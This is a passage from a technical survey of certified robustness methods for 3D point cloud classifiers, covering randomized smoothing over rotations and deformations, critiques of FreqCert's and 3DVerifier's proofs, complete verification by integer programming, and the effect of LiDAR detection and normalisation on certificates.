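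*TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) smoothed PointNets in this way on ModelNet40. For an l2 distance of 0.1, certified accuracy was 61.9 percent with 16 points per cloud, 70.8 percent with 64 and 77.3 percent with 256. The same l2 distance allows less movement per point in a larger cloud, so these figures do not show that larger clouds tolerate more scanner error.

Converting to the l∞ distance shows the disadvantage of this. An l∞ distance of 0.01 can correspond to an l2 distance of 0.14 for 64 points and 0.28 for 256. Certified accuracy was 64.4 percent at 64 points and 47.0 percent at 256, compared with about 71 and 67 percent for 3DCertify with provable training.

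### Noise on the angle

Guarantees based on adding random noise to point coordinates cover only tiny rotations. Rotating a cloud by 1 degree moves a point at distance 0.5 from the axis by 0.0087. If all 1,024 points lie at that distance, the Euclidean distance between the original and rotated clouds, taken over all coordinates, is 0.28, more than twice the certified radius of 0.116.

Chu and colleagues therefore apply the noise to the angle. Their smoothed classifier rotates the cloud about a fixed axis by random angles and takes a vote over the rotated copies. If an adversary rotates the cloud by α and the classifier then rotates it by ε, the total rotation is α + ε. The attack only shifts the centre of a one-dimensional noise distribution, so the same formula applies, with σ and R in degrees. With σ = 10 degrees and the vote from the earlier example, the certificate covers rotations of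 up to 23.3 degrees, however many points the cloud has.

The argument works for any transformation whose parameters add up when someone applies it twice. Chu and colleagues call such transformations additive and list rotation about one axis, shearing and twisting. With several parameters α₁, …, α_m, each with its own noise level σᵢ, the label stays the same if

√( (α₁/σ₁)² + … + (α_m/σ_m)² ) < ½ · (Φ⁻¹(p_y) − Φ⁻¹(p_e)).

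A twist followed by a rotation about the same axis is also additive. With noise of 30 degrees on the twist and 10 degrees on the rotation, a 20-degree twist combined with a 5-degree rotation makes the left side of the inequality 0.83. A 99 percent vote makes the right side 2.33, so the certificate easily covers this combination.

General rotations are what Chu and colleagues call composable. Two rotations in a row always equal one rotation, but if their axes differ, the angles do not simply add. Tapering lacks even this property. A point at height z has its horizontal coordinates multiplied by 1 + θz, so two tapers multiply them by

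(1 + θ₁z)(1 + θ₂z) = 1 + (θ₁ + θ₂)z + θ₁θ₂z²,

and no single taper produces the last term. The paper puts tapering in a wider class of "indirectly composable" transformations, where some larger family of changes, such as arbitrary movements of the points, leads from one transformed cloud to another.

### Covering a range with samples

For general rotations and tapers, TPC again adds noise to the coordinates and certifies many transformed copies of the cloud separately. Each certificate covers every cloud within its l2 radius. If the copies are close enough together, the certified regions also cover every transformation in between. Wu, Wicker and colleagues used similar reasoning for image grids in 2018, but they needed a Lipschitz constant for the network, whereas smoothing provides the radius without one.

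For tapering, the spacing follows from the geometry. If the cloud fits in a ball of radius 1, a point's height times its distance from the axis is at most ½, so changing the taper by t moves each point by at most t/2 and the whole cloud by at most t√n/2. With M + 1 evenly spaced copies between −θ₀ and θ₀, no taper is further than θ₀/M from a copy. The certificate therefore holds for the whole range if every copy has a radius of at least

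θ₀ · √n / (2M).

With θ₀ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.116 at every copy, a cloud of 64 points needs 19 copies and a cloud of 1,024 points needs 70.

General rotations require a grid over the direction of the axis as well as the angle, so the number of copies grows with M³. For 64 points, rotations of up to 10 degrees and the same radius, the paper's bounds require roughly 30,000 copies. TPC queries the classifier on 10,000 noisy versions of each copy and divides the permitted error probability among the copies, so the certificate for the whole range keeps 99.9 percent confidence. The paper reports an average time of 9.56 milliseconds per cloud for general rotations of up to 15 degrees. That time can hardly include so many queries, so it probably doesn't cover the whole certification.

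On 64-point clouds, TPC certified 78.5 percent of objects for rotations of up to 5 degrees about any axis, 69.2 percent for up to 10 degrees and 55.5 percent for up to 15. Its certificates for additive transformations covered much larger angles. TPC certified 81.3 percent of objects for every rotation about the vertical axis and 64.3 percent for twists of up to 180 degrees. Replacing PointNet with CurveNet, which groups points along curves on the surface, raised the share for twists to 86.2 percent. The proof did not have to change, whereas a verifier like 3DCertify needs bounds for each new kind of layer.

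### 3DeformRS and what its certificate covers

Pérez, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *3DeformRS*, reached a similar method by way of images. Alfarra and colleagues had already smoothed image classifiers over the parameters of a deformation, such as an angle or a shift. They had to interpolate, because the pixels of a rotated image no longer fall on the grid. Points can go anywhere, so 3DeformRS omits this step. Its smoothed classifier is

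g_φ(x) = the label that N most often gives to x + ν(φ + ε),

where φ holds the parameters of the deformation, ν is the resulting displacement of each point, and ε is the noise.

For rotations, the noise is uniform between −λ and λ, and with a single angle the certificate covers every change δ with

|δ| ≤ λ · (p_y − p_e).

A counting argument like PointGuard's gives the same result. Shifting the noise interval by δ replaces a share |δ|/(2λ) of the angles. In the worst case, the classifier predicted y at all the lost angles and predicts the runner-up at all the new ones, so y's lead shrinks by |δ|/λ. With λ = 20 degrees and a vote of 95 to 3 percent, the certificate covers rotations up to 18.4 degrees. If the noise covers the full circle evenly, turning the input does not change the distribution of copies, so the smoothed classifier gives the same label at every angle.

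The certificate compares g_φ with g_φ₊δ, two classifiers that both start from the original cloud x. A deployed classifier instead receives a cloud that is already deformed and adds its noise to that. Pérez and colleagues treat the two cases as equivalent, which is correct for additive deformations (single-axis rotation, shearing, twisting, translation and coordinate noise). For tapering, the two cases differ by the term δεz², the product that led Chu and colleagues to the sampling argument. Similar terms appear for rotations about several axes and for general linear maps. The certificates that Pérez and colleagues report for these non-additive deformations therefore cover an adversary who sets the parameters inside the classifier, but do not automatically cover one who supplies a deformed cloud.

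The measurements cover four networks on point clouds of 1,024 points each. The table gives the average certified radius in degrees for rotation about the vertical axis and as an l2 distance for coordinate noise.

| Network | Rotation, ModelNet40 | Rotation, ScanObjectNN | Noise, ModelNet40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 151 | 17 | 0.09 |
| PointNet++ | 83 | not compared here | 0.07 |
| DGCNN | 74 | not compared here | 0.10 |
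| CurveNet | 44 | not compared here | 0.08 |

The ScanObjectNN column gives only PointNet, because the useful comparison is between its ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN versions. Only the ModelNet40 version was trained with random rotations about the vertical axis, which probably explains most of the drop from 151 to 17 degrees, although scanned objects are also harder to recognise. In a separate test, training PointNet++ and DGCNN on deformed shapes enlarged most of their certificates and changed their ordinary accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points.

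3DeformRS is fast because its running time does not depend on the size of the rotation. Certifying the test set took about 40 seconds per noise level on a CPU and 7 seconds on a GPU. On the same CPU, 3DCertify took about 13,000 seconds for rotations of 1 degree and 89,000 for 10 degrees. The paper's claimed 20-fold speed-up allows for 100 noise levels, although the comparison used 18 or fewer.

For the comparison with 3DCertify, Pérez and colleagues tried several noise levels and kept the largest radius found for each object. Each noise level defines a different smoothed classifier, so there may be no single classifier that has all the reported certificates. The chance of error also adds up over the attempts, and with 18 attempts at 0.1 percent each, it can reach 1.8 percent per object. Fixing one noise level in advance would avoid both problems but would probably give smaller certificates.

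### Certified rotations compared

| | 3DCertify | TPC | 3DeformRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier covered | Original PointNet | Vote over noisy or rotated copies | Vote over rotated copies |
| Base network | PointNet without T-Nets | PointNet trained on the transformation | 3DCertify's PointNets |
| Chance of a false certificate | None | 0.1% | 0.1% per noise level |
| One axis, ±3 degrees, 1,024 points | 37.1% of correct objects | 90.5% of all objects | 100% of correct objects |
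| One axis, ±60 degrees, 64 points | 95.7% of correct objects | 83.8% of all objects | Over 90% |
| Three axes, ±5 degrees, 64 points | 58.7% of correct objects | 69.2% of all objects | No figure |

The percentages have different denominators, so Chu and colleagues converted 3DCertify's results into shares of all objects. Their figures imply a conversion factor of about 0.846, which gives 3DCertify 81.0 percent at ±60 degrees, slightly less than TPC's 83.8. But 3DCertify's own sample probably had 92 correctly classified objects in 100, which would raise its result to 88 percent, more than TPC achieved on a different sample. For three axes, the same conversion gives 54 percent, so TPC's lead there is more convincing.

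TPC's largest gains were for other distortions. For twists of up to 20 degrees, it certified 83.8 percent of objects, compared with 20.3 percent (a converted figure) for 3DCertify. Part of this gap is due to how Lorenz and colleagues ran their verifier, since they did not split the range of twists into smaller pieces.

Smoothing clearly performs better at 1,024 points. 3DeformRS used the same trained networks as 3DCertify, so its 100 percent result suggests that the networks usually recognise rotated shapes and that much of 3DCertify's decline comes from loose bounds. The result doesn't prove this, because a smoothed classifier can keep its label while the base network misclassifies some of the copies. Each misclassified copy within the permitted angles is an adversarial example for the base network, and a smoothing run finds it without extra work.

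### Networks that ignore rotation

If a base network gives the same label to every rotated copy of a cloud, the coordinate certificate can cover far more. Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, so the smoothed classifier ignores rotation as well. Suppose it has a certificate of radius R at x. An altered cloud x′ is then safe if some rotation brings it within R of x:

min over all rotations Q of ‖Qx′ − x‖ ≤ R.

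In 2022, Schuchardt and Günnemann developed certificates that use invariance in this way. In the earlier example, turning the cloud by 10 degrees moves the points by a total l2 distance of 2.79, about 24 times the radius of 0.116. The ordinary certificate does not cover this rotation, but the invariant one covers it plus a further movement of up to 0.116. The same reasoning applies to reordering the points, since PointNet is designed to give the same output for any order.

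Invariance can also enlarge R itself. The Gaussian formula assumes the worst case, a classifier with a flat boundary, which is not invariant to rotation. A proof that uses invariance to exclude this case may guarantee a larger R than the standard formula.

These arguments require exact invariance. Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2027), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, measured how ten networks respond to rotation, noise and missing points on five datasets. They compared each network's internal description of a shape under mild and severe changes and recorded the average loss of similarity. Under vertical-axis rotation on ModelNet40, the loss was statistically indistinguishable from zero for RIConv and 0.002 for RISurConv, both of which are designed to be invariant. It was 0.259 for PointNet.

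An average near zero does not prove anything about a single shape, so the guarantee has to come from how the network is built, for instance from using only distances and angles between points. RISurConv's result is a reason to check that the code preserves the invariance too.

In the benchmark's ModelNet40 tests, noise also caused larger losses for the invariant networks RIConv++ (0.537) and RIConv (0.447) than for PointNet (0.143) and DGCNN (0.105). The severe setting was σ = 0.05, as in the worked example. A network that recognises fewer noisy copies wins fewer votes, which shrinks R and may cancel part of the gain from invariance. Training networks to describe clean and altered shapes alike seems to help. After Chowdhury and colleagues did this, RIConv++ and the conventional network PointMLP both reached 82.3 percent average accuracy on a separate set of corrupted shapes.

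### FreqCert's vote over frequency bands

FreqCert, the method in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, is meant to certify robustness to small movements of all the points without adding noise. It links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight of exp(−d²), where d is its length. The graph Fourier transform then uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from these weights. Each eigenvector is a pattern of values over the points. A pattern's frequency reflects how quickly it varies between neighbouring points, and FreqCert keeps the 128 patterns with the lowest frequencies.

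A point's dominant frequency is the pattern in which it has the largest squared value. FreqCert divides the frequencies into 32 overlapping bands, centred on 2, 6, 10 and so on up to 126. For each band it draws 128 points at random, favouring those whose dominant frequency is near the centre. A point with dominant frequency 5 has a weight of 0.92 in the band centred on 6, 0.46 in the one centred on 2 and 0.11 in the one centred on 10. The base network labels each of the 32 resulting slices, and FreqCert returns the majority label.

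The paper gives the certified l2 radius as

R* = (Δλ · √K / 8) · √(g₁² + … + g²_{p+1}).

K is the number of frequencies kept, and Δλ is the gap between neighbouring eigenvalues at the cut-off. The g values are the smallest margins among the points, where a margin is meant to measure how far a point is from changing bands. The number p is 15 (the number of slices that may change) divided by the largest number of slices in which one point can appear, rounded down.

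FreqCert reportedly certifies some ModelNet40 shapes up to a distance of 0.12, while randomised smoothing certifies none beyond 0.02. The smoothing baseline used σ = 0.5, which moves each point by about 0.8 on average, nearly the radius of a typical normalised object. At that noise level, the certified radius would be 0.127 even if only 60 percent of a shape's noisy copies were classified correctly, so the baseline must have failed because the network hardly recognised the noisy shapes. Pérez and colleagues chose noise levels to suit the task and obtained an average radius of 0.10 with the same network (DGCNN) and number of points (1,024) as FreqCert's main experiment.

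Certificates published in 2022 by Chu and colleagues and by Pérez and colleagues also contradict FreqCert's claim to be the first certification framework for point clouds under continuous l2 perturbations. Chu and colleagues credit Fischer and colleagues with l2 certificates for point cloud segmentation in 2021. FreqCert's argument that smoothing fails on point clouds, because small movements can change which points are neighbours, conflicts with the Gaussian proof. That proof allows any fixed base classifier, including one whose output changes abruptly when neighbours change.

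### Why FreqCert's proof fails

The objections below are original and have not been peer reviewed, but a reader can check them by hand. The most serious is that the base network may label a slice differently once its points have moved, even if the slice still contains the same points. The proof's reasoning is that small movements leave each point's dominant frequency unchanged, so every slice contains the same points as before and therefore keeps its label.

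A flat plate gives a counterexample. All its points have height 0, and the base network returns "plate" if the highest point is at height 0 or above, and "floor" otherwise. Lowering the whole plate slightly leaves all distances between points unchanged, so the graph, the frequencies and the bands stay the same. With the same random draws, every slice keeps its members, yet all 32 votes change from "plate" to "floor". This happens however small the shift is, so it can happen within any positive radius the formula gives.

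PointGuard and PointCert avoid this problem because their unaffected parts contain no changed points. Under an l2 threat model, every slice can contain moved points, so the proof needs some guarantee about the base network. But the formula for R* depends on neither the network nor the vote counts. A shape that wins by 17 slices to 15 gets the same radius as one that wins all 32, although a single changed vote would produce a tie in the first case.

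Random sampling creates another gap, because FreqCert draws new slices each time it runs and can therefore give the same cloud different labels. The theorem includes no error probability to account for this. Every point also has a positive weight in every band, so one point can in principle appear in all 32 slices. Then p is zero, and the theorem gives no guarantee if even one point changes bands. Fixing the random seed would make the result repeatable, but one altered weight could still change which other points the program draws.

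The argument that points keep their bands does not hold either. In the algorithm, a point's dominant frequency depends on its coordinates only through the graph. The proof treats the patterns as fixed when the point moves, so it leaves out the effect it needs to bound. Even a tiny movement can replace a point's twentieth neighbour with another, removing one link and adding one with a weight close to 1.

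The proof also contains algebra errors. It uses the inequality 2x + x² < x/2 for positive x below ¼, which is false for every such x. Later, √K is wrongly moved from the denominator to the numerator. Correcting only this second error and the constant that depends on it would divide the radius by K/2, or 64, reducing it from 0.12 to about 0.002.

The printed formula for a point's margin also conflicts with the text, which defines the margin as the distance from the centre of any other band. The formula includes the point's own band, so a point with dominant frequency 6, which lies exactly at a centre, gets a margin of zero although it should be among the most secure. With 32 bands, R* is zero once 16 points have dominant frequencies at band centres, which is likely in a cloud of 1,024 points. The reported certificates therefore probably come from a different calculation.

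FreqCert may still be useful as a defence without a proof. Under an attack with an l2 distance of 1.25, PointNet kept 78.9 percent accuracy with FreqCert and 74.8 percent with DUP-Net. However, the attacks in this comparison were probably not adapted to the defences. DUP-Net had already failed completely against an adaptive attack that made somewhat larger changes.

Gaussian smoothing can give a FreqCert-style classifier a valid l2 certificate if the whole procedure, including its random draws, is used as the base classifier. The smoothing proof allows the base classifier to make random choices, as long as it draws them afresh on each run. With 1,000 noisy copies, this would take 1,000 graph Fourier transforms and 32,000 network queries per point cloud. It is an open question whether using the frequency bands would then give a larger radius than smoothing the network directly.

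## 2022 to 2026: proofs for larger networks and exact answers

3DCertify could not analyse a PointNet with T-Nets, and when a proof failed, it could not determine whether a misclassified variant existed. Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) built 3DVerifier to address the first problem. The second requires a complete method. A search of preprints from 2023 onwards found no complete verifier for PointNet, although the techniques exist for other networks.

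### Bounds for a product

PointNet multiplies the points by a matrix that its T-Net computes from them, so an adversary who moves the points changes both factors. DeepPoly's bounds stay linear when the network multiplies a value by a fixed weight, but the product of two linear functions is quadratic, and back-substitution can only handle linear bounds.

3DVerifier therefore encloses the product between two linear functions. Suppose x lies between a and b, and y between c and d. Then x − a, y − c and d − y are never negative, so multiplying them in pairs gives

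(x − a)(y − c) ≥ 0, and therefore xy ≥ cx + ay − ac,

(x − a)(d − y) ≥ 0, and therefore xy ≤ dx + ay − ad.

Each bound is off by at most (b − a)(d − c), the product of the two ranges' widths. Halving both ranges cuts the largest error to a quarter.

Take a coordinate x between 0.4 and 0.6 and a matrix entry y between 0.9 and 1.1. The bounds are

0.9x + 0.4y − 0.36 ≤ xy ≤ 1.1x + 0.4y − 0.44.

Now suppose that the T-Net partly undoes the movement of the points, so that x = 0.5 + t and y = 1 − t, with t between −0.1 and 0.1. Substituting these into the bounds gives 0.49 + 0.5t and 0.51 + 0.7t, so the product lies between 0.44 and 0.58. The true range is 0.44 to 0.54. Plain interval arithmetic gives 0.36 to 0.66.

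A second upper bound follows from (b − x)(y − c) ≥ 0. Mu and colleagues show that the two upper bounds enclose the same volume over the whole box, and they always use the first. In this example the second is better because it becomes 0.51 + 0.3t and gives the exact maximum of 0.54. A verifier that tried both might certify somewhat larger changes.

### Forward and backward through a T-Net

The multiplication combines two branches of the network, one from the point itself and one through the T-Net. Ordinary back-substitution would have to retrace both branches for every unit in every later layer.

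3DVerifier retraces each branch only once, using back-substitution to bound the branch's factor by linear functions of the point coordinates. In the forward step, it then combines these functions with the product formula to bound the product directly in terms of the input, and stores the resulting bounds. For a unit in a later layer, it substitutes backwards only as far as the multiplication, then uses the stored bounds to express the result in terms of the input. Mu and colleagues adapted this method from a verifier for Transformers, whose attention layers also multiply two computed quantities.

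The shortcut probably loses some precision because it uses stored bounds that were computed separately for each product. If two products depend on the same matrix entry, their errors might cancel when a verifier traces both back through the T-Net together.

### Distances and running times

The experiments used 100 random ModelNet40 shapes and a binary search for the largest l∞ distance that each verifier could certify. To compare 3DVerifier with 3DCertify, Mu and colleagues first left out the T-Nets. The table gives the average certified distances and the time for one search step, of up to ten. All the networks in the table use maximum pooling. The last column gives the smaller of the average distances at which two attacks succeeded.

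| Network | 3DVerifier | 3DCertify | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 points, 5 layers | 0.0137 in 0.4 s | 0.0079 in 0.5 s | 0.0222 |
| 64 points, 9 layers | 0.0051 in 8 s | 0.0036 in 51 s | 0.0201 |
| 512 points, 5 layers | 0.0108 in 8 s | 0.0070 in 19 s | 0.0243 |
| 512 points, 9 layers (10 shapes) | 0.0052 in 58 s | 0.0030 in 487 s | 0.0174 |
| 1,024 points, 5 layers | 0.0135 in 14 s | 0.0085 in 21 s | 0.0345 |

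The fourth row covers only ten shapes because 3DCertify stopped after a few samples on that network. 3DVerifier certified distances 42 to 73 percent larger in these tests. The largest speed-up the paper reports is about tenfold, for a nine-layer network with average pooling, although it claims an "orders-of-magnitude improvement" in efficiency.

3DVerifier verified nine-layer networks with a T-Net on clouds of 1,024 points in about 128 seconds. Mu and colleagues verified their largest network, which had 13 layers and 645,425 trainable parameters, only on clouds of 64 points, in about 24 seconds. That network's layer list shows one T-Net and 512 pooled features, whereas the original PointNet has two T-Nets and 1,024 pooled features.

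The certified distances for networks with a T-Net are suspiciously large. For 64 points, nine layers and maximum pooling, the average is 0.541 with a T-Net and 0.0051 without one. The paper does not explain this hundredfold difference. If the shapes fit in a ball of radius 1, as is usual for ModelNet40, moving every coordinate by 0.54 is enough to turn a chair into many other objects. Sun and colleagues brought a PointNet's accuracy to zero at 0.075.

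One row of the results is also inconsistent. For a five-layer network with average pooling, the smallest certified distance among the 100 shapes is 0.021, but the smallest successful attack has a distance of 0.01. These figures cannot both be right, because the paper states that all experiments used the same shapes.

The printed rule for maximum pooling is also wrong. It uses the input xₖ that can reach the highest value as an upper bound on the maximum. If x₁ can be as high as 0.25 and x₂ ranges from 0 to 1, the rule gives x₂ as the upper bound, which is wrong when x₂ is 0 and x₁ is 0.25. DeepPoly uses the highest value x₂ can reach, which is 1, and Mu and colleagues say they built on DeepPoly, so this may be a misprint. If the program follows the printed rule, its certificates for networks with maximum pooling are not proofs. These objections are original and have not been peer reviewed.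 They do not affect the product bounds, which are correct.

### Writing the network as an integer program

A complete method has to work with the exact function the network computes. A network built from weighted sums, ReLU units and maxima is piecewise linear, meaning that it is a linear function within each of many regions of the input space. A mixed-integer program encodes the choice of region with variables that can only be 0 or 1.

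For a ReLU unit z = max(0, v), with v between a negative number l and a positive number u, the program uses one such variable s and the constraints

z ≥ 0, z ≥ v, z ≤ u · s, z ≤ v − l · (1 − s).

If s is 1, the second and fourth constraints force z to equal v. If s is 0, the first and third force z to be 0. For a maximum, the program has one 0-or-1 variable per input, and exactly one of these variables must be 1. The maximum must equal the input whose variable is 1 and be at least as large as all the others.

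A solver then checks whether any permitted input gives another class a score at least as high as the correct one's, as in GNNev for graph networks. If none does, the network is robust. An input that gives another class a higher score than the correct one is an adversarial example. Both results hold for the original network.

The solver's constraints must be piecewise linear, which limits the threat models it can treat exactly. It can exactly encode small independent movements of the points, measured by the l∞ distance, and shearing, which is linear in its parameters. Rotations contain sines and cosines, so the program can only include an enclosure of them. A T-Net can't be encoded exactly either, because it multiplies variables together, and a product of two variables is not piecewise linear.

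### Why exact answers are expensive

The original PointNet computes 1,344 ReLU values for each point before pooling, or about 1.4 million for a cloud of 1,024 points. Reluplex, an early exact solver, handled networks with about 300 ReLUs. A ReLU whose input cannot change sign within the permitted range needs no 0-or-1 variable, so robustness to very small changes is much easier to verify.

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, as *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) recounts. For point deletion, a small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Take the logical formula

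(P or not Q) and (not P or not R),

and represent each letter by a point, which counts as true if it remains in the cloud. A PointNet can give each point its own feature, with the value 1 if the point is present and 0 if it is missing. The unit max(0, Q − P) is then 1 exactly when the first bracket is false, and max(0, P + R − 1) is 1 exactly when the second is false. Let the head return the wrong label only if both units are 0. The full cloud gets the correct label, but deleting R makes both brackets true and changes it.

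The same construction works for any formula. An algorithm that quickly found adversarial deletions in every PointNet could therefore quickly decide whether any such formula can be true, which no known algorithm can do. This result concerns the hardest cases, and a trained network may be much easier to check than one built to encode a formula.

### The ceiling for linear bounds

Incomplete verifiers avoid this cost by bounding each unit separately, which limits how precise they can be. Consider a network with a single input t between −1 and 1, two ReLU units and a lead for the correct class of

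0.2 + max(0, t) − max(0, t − 0.5).

The lead is never below 0.2, so the network is robust. But the proof fails if we replace each unit by its tightest convex enclosure, the triangle bounded below by 0 and v and above by a straight line. For the second unit, the upper line is 0.25(t + 1). At t = 0, the first unit can be 0 and the second 0.25 within their triangles, which makes the lead −0.05. No other choice of lines would help, because no convex enclosure of a single unit is smaller than its triangle.

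Salman and colleagues called this limit a "convex relaxation barrier" in the title of a 2019 paper. Better bounds for the maximum, such as those in 3DCertify and MaxLin, may bring a verifier closer to this limit but not past it. To get past it, a verifier has to consider several units together or split the problem into cases.

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) describes the second option, branch and bound, as repeatedly splitting the set of permitted inputs and computing bounds for each part. In the example, one split is enough. If t is at most 0, both units are 0 and the lead is 0.2. If t is at least 0, the first unit equals t, the second is at most 0.5t, and the lead is at least 0.2 + 0.5t.

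A complete verifier may run out of time before it has checked every case. On an image network with maximum pooling, Xiao and colleagues compared MaxLin with α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound tool that had won several verification competitions. MaxLin was up to 96.5 times faster, and its certified accuracy was up to 9.1 percent higher. Since α,β-CROWN is complete, it must have left some images undecided.

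### Exact answers for a single angle

Splitting comes close to a complete method when the change has only one parameter, such as a rotation about one axis. A verifier could process each piece of the range as follows:

1. Run the network on the shape turned to the middle angle. A wrong label is an adversarial example and ends the search.
2. Otherwise, try to certify the whole piece.
3. If the proof fails, halve the piece and repeat both steps on each half.

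The errors in the bounds for the rotated coordinates, the ReLU units and the maxima shrink as the pieces get smaller. If the correct class scores highest at every angle, the proofs eventually succeed. If another class scores higher at some angle, it also does so at neighbouring angles, and the middle angle of some piece will eventually be one of them. The search can continue forever only if the correct class's lead reaches zero at some angle but is never negative.

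Lorenz and colleagues stopped dividing the rotation range at pieces of 2 degrees, which left about 4 of 92 objects undecided for rotations of up to 60 degrees. Halving the failed pieces would probably have settled most of these. When each point can move independently, there are too many parameters to split this way, so a verifier has to split on the ReLU units instead.

### Branching over which inputs change

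The closest current work on changing a limited number of inputs concerns images. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) verifies networks against an adversary who can set up to ε pixels to any value. With ε = 5, a 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of pixels to consider.

FocusBranch first bounds the lead of the correct class from below by a linear function of the pixels. It finds the worst case by computing how much each pixel could lower this function and adding up the ε largest amounts. If the bound is still positive after subtracting this sum, the proof is finished. Otherwise, the program divides the problem into cases, for example one where pixel 1 is among the changed pixels, one where pixel 2 is, and so on. Each case fixes one position and leaves at most ε − 1 changes elsewhere.

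FocusBranch can group positions to reduce the number of cases. For example, pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8 form six pairs, but the three groups {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} cover them all. Before starting, the program samples cases of different kinds to estimate which plan will be fastest. If it has fixed all ε positions and still has no proof, it passes the case to a mixed-integer solver, which either rules out an adversarial example or returns one. The procedure is therefore complete if the solver is complete.

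For five changed pixels, FocusBranch verified 87.2 percent of the candidate cases on fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average, and 85.9 percent on convolutional networks, in 151 seconds. The strongest earlier tool verified 42.5 and 61.4 percent, respectively. The tests covered 13 networks and three datasets of small images.

The branching could carry over to 3D, since a verifier can number the points of a given cloud. The bounds would need more work, because a modified point may go anywhere and its features can therefore take any value that the per-point network produces. After r modifications, however, each feature's maximum is still at least its (r + 1)-th highest original value, as in the certificate for deletions.

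### Voxel grids and medical volumes

Voxel networks are closer to what existing verifiers can handle, because a voxel grid has fixed positions, like an image. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a general verification tool that supports 3D convolution and pooling, the main layers of VoxNet. The tool's intended uses include video classifiers and networks for 3D medical images.

NNV3 describes a set of inputs by a central volume c, several volumes v₁, …, v_m that represent directions of change, and linear constraints on how far the input may move in each direction:

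x = c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m, with Pα ≤ q.

Weighted sums and convolutions map such a set exactly to another of the same form. An exact analysis has to split the set at each ReLU unit whose input could be positive or negative, so the work can grow exponentially with the number of these units. NNV3 can also compute a larger set that contains the exact result, but the analysis is then no longer complete.

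VoxNet's two convolutional layers produce about 143,000 values, roughly a tenth as many as PointNet computes for 1,024 points. If an object fills 1,500 cells, an adversary can choose five to empty in about 6 × 10¹³ ways, about 26 times as many as in FocusBranch's example. Exact certificates for a few emptied cells therefore seem a plausible next step, although larger layers may well make the bounds looser.

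For networks too large for either analysis, NNV3 offers a probabilistic mode based on conformal inference, which samples inputs and predicts a range for the outputs. The guarantee covers how often the outputs for random inputs fall within that range, so it does not rule out a rare adversarial example. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a similar option in NNV's competition entry, which first searches for a counterexample and then attempts a proof.

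These annual competitions could also make progress on 3D networks easier to measure. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports results for eight teams on 12 regular and 8 extended benchmarks, with common file formats and hardware of equal cost. Anyone who writes a piecewise linear PointNet and its permitted changes in these formats can try the same tools on it.

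### Networks that choose their neighbours

The more recent point cloud networks PointNet++, DGCNN and Point Transformer pose a different obstacle because they combine each point with selected neighbours, and the selection depends on the input. Suppose a network gives a point the feature of its nearest neighbour. Neighbour B is 0.500 away and has feature 1, while neighbour C is 0.501 away and has feature 0. If B moves 0.002 further away, C becomes the nearest neighbour and the output jumps from 1 to 0.

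If the permitted movement allows the switch, linear bounds have to include both values, however small the movement is. A complete verifier could treat each selection as a separate case, but every point in the cloud may have several possible selections. The conditions for a switch also compare squared distances, so they do not fit a mixed-integer linear program.

NNV3 verifies graph networks, and Tumlin and colleagues tested it on models of a power grid. In those tests, the links between nodes are fixed, and only the values at the nodes and links vary. Attention involves products of computed quantities, which can be bounded with methods like those in 3DVerifier, but the choice of neighbours is harder to verify.

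A verifier can treat the graph as fixed if no point's neighbours can change. When no point moves further than δ, the distance between two points changes by at most 2δ, so a point keeps its k nearest neighbours if the next one is more than 4δ further away than the k-th. In a dense cloud, some of these gaps are tiny. If they vary at random and average 0.003 among 1,024 points, the smallest is likely to be around 0.000003, which would limit δ to less than a millionth.

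Rotations are easier because they preserve distances between points. PointNet++ selects neighbours by their distance in space, so rotating the whole cloud does not change its selections. A verifier could therefore compute them once for the full range of angles. In DGCNN, this works only for the first layer, because later layers select neighbours by their features, which a rotation can change.

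## 2021 to 2026: from single objects to sensors and scenes

Most of the certificates described so far start from a single object already isolated, centred and scaled. A vehicle's laser scanner, or LiDAR, records a whole street, and software has to find the object before a classifier can label it. Each step between the scan and the classifier can turn a small change in the scan into a large change, or a different kind of change, in the classifier's input.

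### From a scan to a classifier's input

The detector first draws a 3D box around each object it finds. If it misses a pedestrian, the classifier never receives the pedestrian's points, so a certificate for the classifier doesn't help. Many systems have no separate classifier. In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) examined detectors whose final layers produce both boxes and class probabilities. A certificate for a PointNet trained on ModelNet40 doesn't cover any part of such a system.

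*Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also describes detectors with a fixed input range and a fixed maximum number of points or voxels. Moving a point a millimetre out of range deletes it from the input. If a scan fills more voxels than the maximum, extra points in one part of the street may displace voxels in another.

Next, the system crops the scan to the points inside the box. If 200 of a car's 1,000 points lie on its rear surface, a box that ends 10 centimetres short can cut off all of them. Wicker and Kwiatkowska avoided this problem by using KITTI's hand-labelled boxes.

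The system then normalises the object, usually by moving the average of the points to the origin and dividing all coordinates by the distance to the furthest point, so that the object fits in a ball of radius 1. Suppose the furthest point is the tip of a car's antenna and the next furthest is 0.8 from the centre. Deleting the tip from a cloud of 1,024 points moves the centre by only 0.001 but enlarges the rest of the object by a factor of about 1.25. A point at distance 0.5 moves out to about 0.625. If that shift is typical, the remaining points move by a total l2 distance of 4.0, about 34 times the radius of 0.116 in the earlier smoothing example.

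Counting changed points also fails, because almost no point has exactly the same coordinates in both normalised clouds. PointCert's distance between them is therefore about 1,024 instead of 1. The table shows how this normalisation affects other changes to the raw points.

| Change to the raw points | Change after normalisation | Does a certificate computed after normalisation cover it? |
|---|---|---|
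| Shifting the whole object | None | No certificate needed |
| Rotating it about its centre | The same rotation | Yes, with a rotation certificate |
| Shearing it | The same shear, plus a change of scale | Not with a certificate for shearing alone |
| Deleting the furthest point | All other points move outwards | Not with a certificate for one deletion |
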